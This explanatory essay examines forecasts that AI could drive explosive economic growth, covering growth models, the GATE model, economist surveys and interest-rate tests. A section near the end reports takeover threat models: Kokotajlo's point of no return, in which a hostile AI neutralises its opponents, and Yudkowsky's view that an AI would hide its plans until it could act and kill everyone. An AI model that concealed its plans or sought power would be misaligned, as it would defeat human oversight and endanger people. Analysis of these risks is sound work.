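It would also bring d close to 1. A second copy of every factory, with its workers, would roughly double output. Nobody would have to copy the ideas, because both factories can use the same solar panel design at once. In the test above, a 10% rise in output would then lead to a further 13.2% rise, and that to a 17.4% rise.

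Cheaper computing strengthens the effect, because the same research budget buys more machine researchers every year. Suppose computers did all research on a fixed budget, and computing per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. Research effort would grow 32% a year, and with returns to research of 0.32, technology would eventually grow about 9% a year. If computing per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, technology would eventually grow about 14% a year. These are upper estimates, because they assume research needs only computing.

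Machines could also transform research well before they could replace the whole workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million AI workers, if the software were as efficient as the human brain. That is less than 3% of the world's 3.6 billion workers, but 2,000 times the roughly 50,000 AI researchers that Epoch AI assumes.

In 2021, Davidson estimated a more than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100. He multiplied a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-third chance that such AI leads to 30% growth. The AI would have to speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including research and putting new technology to use. Without such AI, he thought growth would most likely slow as population growth slowed.

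Davidson's estimate for the arrival of AI was cautious even in 2021. He drew on a survey whose respondents put the chance of full automation by 2080 at about 30% or 60%, depending on the wording. He also used Cotra's estimate of about 70% for human-level AI by 2080 and his own comparison with past technologies, which gave 15%. His estimate now looks much too low, since updating his own later model with recent data moves human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. If the chance of such AI this century is now 90%, and Davidson's one-in-three chance that it would lead to explosive growth still holds, the chance of explosive growth is 30%.

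His one-in-three estimate has less evidence behind it. He thought there was a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question. China's economy grew 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, and people already manage businesses that grow 30% a year. Neither example is a whole economy at the frontier of technology.

### Benjamin Jones's review

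The economist Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the weak-links model, reviewed Davidson's report and considered 30% growth very unlikely. He objected to the argument that growth could rise tenfold because it has done so before. That ratio depends heavily on the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows well. If growth was once 0.03% instead of 0.3%, it has risen a hundredfold, and by the same argument 300% growth would be possible. He preferred to say that growth has risen by about three percentage points, which gives no precedent for a rise of a further 27.

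Davidson granted that the ratio is unreliable but replied that the other approach would have failed in the past. An economist who used it in 1600, having seen growth rise by a fraction of a percentage point, would have ruled out 3% growth. This is a reason not to dismiss 30% growth out of hand, but it is little evidence that such growth will happen.

Benjamin Jones's main objection was that research and production have bottlenecks. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might make the traffic worse. Someone would have to invent a faster way to travel. In research, many theories can fit the same facts, and researchers need new experiments to choose between them. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for people or machines to build one.

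This objection applies to some fields much more than others. A mathematician or programmer can test many ideas on a computer, but a drug trial has to wait for patients to respond. Research effort R in the ideas equation would then include laboratories and time as well as thinking, so extra computing would raise R by less than the estimates above assume.

Davidson replied that output could grow a great deal before such bottlenecks became serious. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, and some people already consumed more than $1 million a year. Bringing everyone up to that level in 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year and would not require any new kinds of product. Benjamin Jones answered that poor countries mostly fail to adopt technology that already exists, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that Davidson had not explained how AI would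 solve those problems.

Benjamin Jones and Davidson also disagreed about how much AI services could add by themselves. Jones calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by 50%, while Davidson calculated that it would quadruple income. These figures imply elasticities of substitution of about 0.37 and 0.67, so much of their disagreement is about the value of this elasticity, which is poorly measured.

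According to *On not feeling the AGI*, another reviewer, Dietrich Vollrath, thought explosive growth might "eat itself" because spending would shift towards whatever AI improved most slowly. Davidson replied to this kind of objection that AI researchers could turn to whatever people still valued, such as longer lives.

By the end of their exchange, Benjamin Jones and Davidson were closer on how long explosive growth might last. Jones calculated that 30% growth for a century would make people 250 billion times richer, but he found a decade of it more plausible. Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts. A decade of 30% growth would still make the economy 14 times larger.

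### Nine reasons it might not happen

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and estimated how likely each was to block explosive growth if AI could do most or all human jobs.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Shortages of land, energy or equipment | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | 10–33% |
| AI that people cannot trust to do what they want | 10–33% |
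| Statistics that miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research that is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| Customers who prefer human service | 1–10% |
| The record of earlier technologies, which did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at about 50%, near the top of that range, because they think the objections tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if AI were very good at solving problems, it would probably get around several bottlenecks. They consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low.

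**Regulation.** Large training runs need huge data centres, which governments can find and inspect. Erdil and Besiroglu thought governments could enforce limits on runs above about 10²⁷ FLOP for some time, but that better methods would eventually let developers do the same work with much less computation. They also pointed to Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Britain had given up the policy by the 1840s.

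Since then, the case for limits on training runs has weakened. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a limit at 10²⁷ would not have affected them. Chip controls have had more effect, but the 2026 US rules moved computing from Chinese to American customers, which does not necessarily slow world growth.

Physical limits leave room for output to grow by a factor of nearly 100, even without any gain in efficiency. People use roughly a thousandth of the energy that reaches the earth from the sun, and have built on only about 1.5% of the earth's habitable land. At 30% a year, growing that much would take about 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu also apply a rough statistical rule to past growth, which has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era and met one new bottleneck, the slow growth of population. The rule suggests a 40% chance of meeting another before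 growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the true chance is lower because labour and capital together seem to have returns well above the 0.68 that acceleration requires.

The shortages of 2026 lend support to this objection over periods of a few years. Memory, chip-making machines and data centres with enough power all ran short, though none of them is close to a planetary limit. The shortages show that supply can fail to keep up even when buyers will pay several times the usual price. A delay of a few years would not prevent explosive growth later, but a series of such shortages could spread the gains over a longer period.

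**Slow automation.** If AI raised output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. For growth to average at least 30%, the rise would have to take 35 years or less. Automation might be slow if some tasks need vastly more computing than others. Erdil and Besiroglu's largest plausible estimate was that AI that can do everything would need 10¹⁰ times as much computing as AI with a noticeable effect on the economy. They judged that closing this gap would take 30 to 40 years at the very most.

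The technical part of this objection has lost a good deal of support. Effective compute has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, which would close a gap of 10¹⁰ in about ten years. At Cotra's slower rate of 2.3-fold a year, closing it would take 28 years. The objection is still strong when applied to adoption by businesses. AI has improved greatly since 2023, but the Stanford lab had seen no decisive sign of an economic transformation by July 2026.

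Limits to research could block explosive growth only if the returns to research were much lower than 0.32, or if production depended heavily on inputs that people can't increase. Even then, output could grow quickly for a while as firms bought more AI workers, without any new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore put the chance that these limits would block explosive growth at 10% or less.

The view that returns to research are falling has gained some support from the finding by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon that productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If research effort has grown exponentially over the same period, each unit of effort must now add less to productivity. Falling returns would weaken the feedback from ideas, but not the growth that comes from adding AI workers.

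Some of the remaining objections are easier to quantify. If people had to supervise a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were a third, fully automating the rest would raise output only eightfold. If that increase took more than eight years, growth would average less than 30% a year. Poor statistics seem to be a smaller problem. One study found that counting free online content would have raised US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014.

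### Investment, computing and automation in GATE

*GATE* puts part of this feedback into a model that anyone can run online. In the model, the world divides its output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research into better chips and software. The investment in AI increases effective compute, which people use to train more capable AI models and run AI workers. Those workers raise output, part of which pays for the next year's investment.

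Chips and software improve according to the ideas equation, with research effort measured in money. Epoch AI sets λ at 0.14 for both, so a tenfold increase in research spending makes progress only 38% faster at first. For chips, the doubling time would fall from 2.5 years to about 1.8. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, but better hardware helps only when people buy new chips. About 30% of the computing stock wears out or fails each year.

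The share of tasks that AI can do depends on the effective compute used in training. Machines do about 10% of tasks at the start, and full automation takes 10^36.5 FLOP, a rough central estimate that Epoch AI based on Cotra's report. Over most of that range, each tenfold increase in compute automates roughly another 14% of tasks. Letting a model work longer on a problem can replace some of this training, with at most the same effect as using about 300 times as much training compute.

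Automating a task is worthwhile only if the AI worker is cheap enough to run, so growth depends on the price of computing. In Epoch AI's default settings, matching a person at the hardest tasks takes 10²⁴ FLOP a year. At the 2025 price of 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar, the chips would cost $1 million. If hardware price-performance doubles every 2.5 years and software efficiency doubles every 16 months, the cost falls tenfold in about three years, and better hardware accounts for about a third of the fall.

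### GATE's growth paths

With the model's default settings, world growth reaches 23% in 2027, while the IMF expects 3.4%. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call the 23% figure extremely unlikely, and the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, were just as incredulous. Potlogea and Ho added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure whether AI can automate more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose a task cannot move to another.

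| Share of tasks that AI can do | Setting | World growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Default | more than 20% |
| 40% | All three obstacles | 12% |
| 50–70% | Default | 30% |
| Close to 100% | All three obstacles | more than 30% |

The shares are more informative than the dates, because the model's path for investment is unrealistic. In the model, the world spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, whereas the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital. The default version assumes a single planner who knows for certain that AI will eventually do every task and that wages worth about $50 trillion a year are at stake. Potlogea and Ho treat the difference in spending as modest evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It could instead reflect the planner knowing far more than any investor can, and the implausible growth figure for 2027 makes this more likely.

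Other models with full automation also give very fast growth. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises one by Korinek and Suh in which, if AI can do all work within 20 years, growth rises about tenfold to 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%.

### Hardware and substitution

According to Epoch AI, the settings that matter most in GATE include the returns to hardware and software research and the computing required for automation. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61 by default, but Potlogea and Ho report that much lower values usually still allow a large acceleration within the first five years.

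A simplified calculation shows how hardware and substitution affect growth. Suppose machines do automated tasks at negligible cost, workers move freely to the remaining tasks, and the stock of capital keeps pace with output. Then

growth = share of the remaining tasks automated each year / (1 − elasticity of substitution).

The table applies this formula at the point where AI can do half of all tasks, assuming each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 14% of all tasks. Jones and Tonetti use the lower elasticity, 0.3.

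| Source of growth in effective compute | Tasks automated per year | Output growth, elasticity 0.61 | Output growth, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only, doubling every 2.5 years | 1.7% | 9% | 5% |
| Chips only, doubling every 1.7 years | 2.5% | 13% | 7% |
| Spending and algorithms at their recent pace, no better chips | 12% | 84% | 41% |
| All three at their recent pace | 14% | 108% | 51% |

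Improvements in chips alone would give fast growth but not explosive growth. The largest figures are far too high to take literally, because factories and power stations could not double every year, and spending on computing could not keep growing at its recent pace. Moving from the higher elasticity to the lower one roughly halves growth in every row, a bigger effect than the difference between the two hardware trends.

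*GATE* also doesn't model robots, so its AI workers can do physical tasks without bodies, which makes growth too fast. It makes growth too slow by holding technology constant outside chips and AI software, so AI never discovers a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. Epoch AI left out this wider research partly because adding it would often make output infinite at a finite date, which the model's method of choosing investments cannot handle. *GATE*'s fast growth therefore comes from more computing and more AI workers, without the general technological progress that Davidson's argument depends on.

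## Using growth rates to test forecasts of transformative AI

Models of full automation predict growth of 20% or 30% a year, compared with 3% today. The difference is large enough that ordinary output statistics would eventually confirm or refute these predictions. Forecasters would like to know sooner, so they have used growth rates to define how much warning the world would get, asked economists what growth they expect, and looked in the bond market for signs that investors expect an acceleration.

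### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a way to measure whether powerful AI arrives gradually. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. He also predicted an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

| Time in which output doubles | Growth per year |
|---|---|
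| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano expects what people call a "slow takeoff", but 19% growth is almost four times the world's rate in 1950–1973, the fastest period in Roodman's data. He reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a very powerful one, and companies will already be making a lot of money from it. He expects the gap between the two to last years. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

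The prediction describes the shape of the acceleration but not its date, so it would be equally correct if the four-year doubling began in 2030 or 2090.

A slow takeoff could still feel sudden. In an example from *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows 3% a year, and it starts when AI output is a little over 1% of human output.

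| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | 4% |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Output grows 2.2-fold in the first four years and doubles in the fifth, so Christiano's prediction comes true, even though annual growth rises from 4% to 102% in five years. If AI output grew fivefold a year, total output would rise only about 50% in the four years before the one-year doubling, and the prediction would fail. The threshold is AI output growth of a little above threefold a year. Epoch AI's recent figures fall on either side of it. Total computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year and capacity to run AI agents 4.6-fold, though neither figure measures AI output.

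There are few clear historical precedents for a fast takeoff in this sense. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without having doubled over the preceding interval four times as long. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so the case does not strictly count. Whether it counts depends on a fall in output between 1100 and 1300, and the data are very uncertain.

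### What economists and AI experts expect

Few economists expect growth anywhere near these rates, even if AI becomes extremely capable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the questions. They gave forecasts for the US economy, both overall and assuming AI reaches one of three capability levels by 2030.

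| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days; taxis drive themselves anywhere people can drive | 47% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; robots can help in any home or factory | 14% |

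An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and participants had to judge how quickly businesses would use it.

| Median forecast of US growth per year | Overall, 2030 | Overall, 2050 | Rapid scenario, 2030 | Rapid scenario, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
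| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Each figure is an average over the five years up to the date. Even at the highest rate, 5.3%, the economy would take more than 13 years to double. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles are 1% and 7%, and the AI experts' are 2.3% and 9.3%.

The economists' most common reason was slow adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast is that people will use generative AI in only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. They also expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, which would hold down output unless machines made up for the lost labour. Their other reasons included an ageing population, trade wars,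 and shortages of energy and chips.

These forecasts may be too close to past experience because the survey form prominently displayed historical data, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge could have anchored the answers. The sample is also small and self-selected. About 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from their list of well-known names. Even so, it is striking that most of the AI experts did not forecast explosive growth when they were free to do so.

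### What the forecasters disagree about

In 2025 Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the variance in economists' forecasts of 2030 growth into four parts.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
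| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Economists' uncertainty is much larger than the disagreement among them. They disagree mainly about how a given level of AI would affect growth, which accounts for roughly fifty times as much variance as their disagreement about how likely that level is.

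The result depends on these economists expecting the rapid scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth, so whether it happens makes little difference to their forecasts. If they had expected it to bring 10% growth, with the same 14% probability, differences between the scenarios would account for most of the variance. The survey therefore explains the disagreement among these economists better than their disagreement with people who expect explosive growth, few of whom seem to have taken part.

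Participants could also have pictured different AI capabilities when they read "rapid", in which case some of their apparent disagreement about economics would be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because the written answers described broadly similar capabilities. A separate panel in February 2026 provides some support for this. Its members thought rapid progress was more likely, but their economic forecasts were almost the same.

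### The interest-rate test

Output figures describe the past, while the price of a 30-year bond depends on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and lenders must offer them a higher return before they will. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. The standard formula is

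r = ρ + g / σ.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption per person, and ρ is the extra return people need simply because they prefer to have things sooner. The elasticity σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1:

ordinary growth of 1%: r = 1% + 1% = 2%

explosive growth of 30%: r = 1% + 30% = 31%.

Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2. Even at 2, explosive growth would imply a rate of 16%. Extinction risk raises ρ, so a 1% chance each year adds about one percentage point to the rate.

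Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, because fast growth could raise share prices while extinction would make shares worthless. The prospect of either would raise real interest rates. In an earlier version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

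Chow and colleagues also checked whether growth and interest rates move together in practice. They measured real rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so they didn't need to estimate expected inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. This is reasonable evidence for the direction of the effect at ordinary growth rates, but none of it comes from an economy about to grow 30% a year.

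### How much probability a bond price can hide

The 31% figure assumes that investors are certain. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that if investors are uncertain, a bond's price is an average of what it would be worth in each possible future. With the values of ρ and σ above and steady growth of 1%, a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years is worth 55 cents today. If growth jumps to 30% after 15 years, the bond is worth just over one cent today, because a dollar will mean so little to people that rich. A 50% chance of the jump makes the price about 28 cents and the interest rate 4.3%.

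| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after 15 years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 15.7% |

The rate rises slowly at first because almost all of the bond's value comes from futures in which nothing dramatic happens. A chance of extinction would affect the rate in nearly the same way as a chance of explosive growth, since extinction would also make the bond worthless.

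The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest for 20 to 25 years, according to Halperin in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). In this simple calculation, that rate matches a 20% chance of explosive growth if ordinary growth is 1%, but no chance if ordinary growth is 1.75%. The test is therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth within 15 years, but it can't distinguish a small chance from none.

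Halperin describes the test as a "gut check" for growth of 10% or more. Growth of 5% would be astounding, he says, but hard to detect in interest rates. Long-term rates had risen by about 3.5 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because central banks were fighting inflation. Rates can also rise when AI companies compete to borrow money for data centres, whether or not the rest of the economy is about to grow faster. Meta, for example, had just issued a bond of about $27 billion.

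### Why rates might not rise

The formula works only if growth makes an extra dollar less valuable to people. Chow and colleagues describe two cases in which it might not. First, new products could keep money valuable however rich people became. For example, a person today might pay a great deal for a drug that adds twenty healthy years, and would save for it if it were coming soon. Second, people might care mainly about being richer than others, and growth that enriched everyone equally wouldn't change their relative position. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

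Uncertainty can also lower interest rates. Someone who thinks AI might either make them rich or leave them without a job may save more as a precaution, even if the average outcome is good.

How growth affects interest rates may depend most on who gains from it. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca that allows for different kinds of households. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi say this can happen when the gains go to people who own risky assets, while those whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer.

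In an earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households compete for wealth before AI arrives, which could instead push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. The direction of the effect evidently depends on assumptions about ownership that nobody can yet check, so low interest rates are weaker evidence against fast growth than the basic formula implies.

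### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi measured how US government bond yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices, moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI raised expected growth in the way Chow and colleagues describe.

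Yields fell mainly around releases that made forecasters on the website Metaculus expect general AI sooner. Yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were good news about AI in other respects.

Thirty dates is a small sample, and a lot of other news moved the bond market in those years. Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with those for randomly chosen dates, dropped up to three releases at a time and controlled for economic surprises. The results still showed a fall throughout these checks, although it was not always statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence that AI news affects long-term bonds, but it doesn't show why.

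Under the standard formula, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for investors to become gloomier about growth whenever AI improved faster than expected. Other explanations for the fall in yields seem at least as plausible. AI profits might go to wealthy households that save a lot and buy bonds, or they might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Yields could then fall while investors became more optimistic, so a forecaster can't infer expected growth from yields without knowing which explanation is right.

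### AI in the output figures for 2025 and 2026

World growth was 3.5% in 2025 and is expected to be 3.1% in 2026, which shows no sign of an acceleration. According to the IMF, though, demand for AI has offset an energy shock, so growth would have been weaker without that demand.

Most of AI's visible effect so far comes from building data centres, which adds to output while companies are spending more each year:

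contribution to growth = (increase in investment − increase in imports) / last year's output.

Wachter and Wachter reported that the five largest US technology firms spent about $380 billion on capital in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly twice that in 2026. The extra $380 billion would equal 1.3% of annual US output, which is about $30 trillion. Imported chips and other equipment count as another country's output. If they made up half of the extra spending, it would add about 0.6 percentage points to US growth, or a quarter of the 2.3% that the IMF expects.

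This is a rough upper estimate because some of the spending is unrelated to AI, some takes place abroad, and part of the increase in 2026 came from higher memory prices rather than extra output. AI investment may also have taken workers and money from other projects. On the other hand, official price indexes can miss improvements in computers and so understate how much equipment companies bought.

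A building boom adds to growth only while it keeps getting bigger. If spending stayed at its 2026 level in 2027, it would contribute nothing to growth that year, even though companies would still be buying $760 billion of equipment. If it fell back to $380 billion, it would subtract as much as it had added. A building boom can't by itself bring about transformative growth, because raising US growth from 2.3% to 19% that way would require companies to increase their spending by about $5 trillion in a single year, all of it on American goods and labour.

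People with useful AI tools can produce more in the same time, so their gains should appear in productivity. US output per hour grew 1.9% a year over the five years to 2025, and total factor productivity grew 1.0%, according to Karger and colleagues. Neither rate is unusual, and the acceleration that Brynjolfsson sees in 2025 remains in doubt.

Small gains would be hard to see. The economists in the survey expect the share of working hours in which people use generative AI to rise from about 3% in 2024 to 10% in 2030. If it saves a quarter of the time in those hours, and people use the saved time to produce more, productivity growth would be 0.3 percentage points a year higher, which is less than it ordinarily varies from year to year. For comparison, the computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points to total factor productivity growth.

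Ordinary growth today is also weak evidence that growth will stay ordinary over the next decade. In the example where AI output triples every year, total output is still growing at 3.3% six years before the end of a year in which it doubles. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence against models that predicted 20% growth by then, but only weak evidence against a forecast of 20% growth in the 2030s.

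### Could the important moment come before growth speeds up?

Kokotajlo thinks growth is a poor gauge for people worried about AI's dangers. They care about the point of no return, after which they can do little to reduce the risk. Growth speeds up only after companies throughout the economy have adopted AI. A hostile AI system would only have to neutralise its opponents, which could take much less time. The world might therefore pass the point of no return years before statisticians recorded unusual growth.

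Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other societies had lost much of their ability to change the outcome. World growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. He admits that the comparison is loose and that people could find others. The example shows that power can shift long before total output does, but the conquest took two centuries, so it is a poor example of a sudden takeover.

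In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected growth to remain around 5% a year until an AI system suddenly killed everyone. He thinks regulation and slow institutions limit growth more than technology does. He argues that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic. Similarly, an AI that could build houses cheaply would still need permission to build them. He also thinks an AI system that could hide most of its plans would wait to act until it could hide all of them, so weaker systems would give little warning.

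Yudkowsky was responding to Christiano's 2018 case for gradual change. Christiano had argued that developers try hard to make each system useful, so a slightly weaker system should have almost as large an effect as its successor. He reasoned that if investors would pay for an AI that could take over the world, they would have paid half as much six months earlier for one that could transform the economy. He also expects AI products to spread faster as AI improves, because powerful systems could do much of the work of introducing them. He accepts that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to the usual pattern of gradual progress.

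Events since 2021 partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Customers already pay a great deal for systems weaker than transformative AI, broadly as Christiano expected, and Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold in a year. But world economic growth has stayed close to 3% a year while AI has improved enormously, which fits Yudkowsky's view that institutions hold output back. Neither trend settles their main disagreement, which is about systems more powerful than any in use.

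Interest rates could in principle reveal the risk of a catastrophe that would not show up in output figures, because a bond loses its value if nobody survives to collect the money. That works only if investors see the danger coming, and in Yudkowsky's scenario most people do not. What AI systems can do and how well people can control them are better evidence of the danger. Output is still the natural measure for testing forecasts about the economy itself.

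### Value that GDP leaves out

GDP could also miss large changes because it counts only what people sell or statisticians can price. An AI system that designed weapons in secret or built machines for its own use might add almost nothing to GDP.

Measured growth can also hardly reflect large differences in what AI can do if AI lowers only some prices. Suppose AI makes half of everything people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the rest unchanged. A fixed basket of goods that cost $100 now costs $50 + $5 = $55, so the same income buys 1.8 times as much of it. If AI had made that half 10,000 times cheaper, a thousandfold greater reduction, the basket would cost just over $50 and the same income would buy 2.0 times as much.

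That is only partly a fault in the statistics. If people still spend heavily on housing and care that AI has not made cheaper, they are not thousands of times better off, for the same reason that bottlenecks limit growth in the models of automation. Statistical agencies also update their baskets as spending changes, which can alter the figures substantially. The problem is more serious for new products, which have no price from the previous year for comparison.

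Some of the most optimistic forecasters in the survey doubted that GDP would still be useful. They wondered whether US GDP would include production in space, or whether the United States would still exist, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure technological progress instead. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they ask readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Human decisions would not speed up to match. They compare the situation to a century of normal progress in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

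World output grows about 19-fold in a century at 3% a year. If output kept pace with technology, the same increase in ten years would mean growth of 34% a year, just above Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. But technology could advance that fast while output lagged far behind. In that case, a measure of discoveries might give earlier warning than GDP, but it would require an agreed way to count them.
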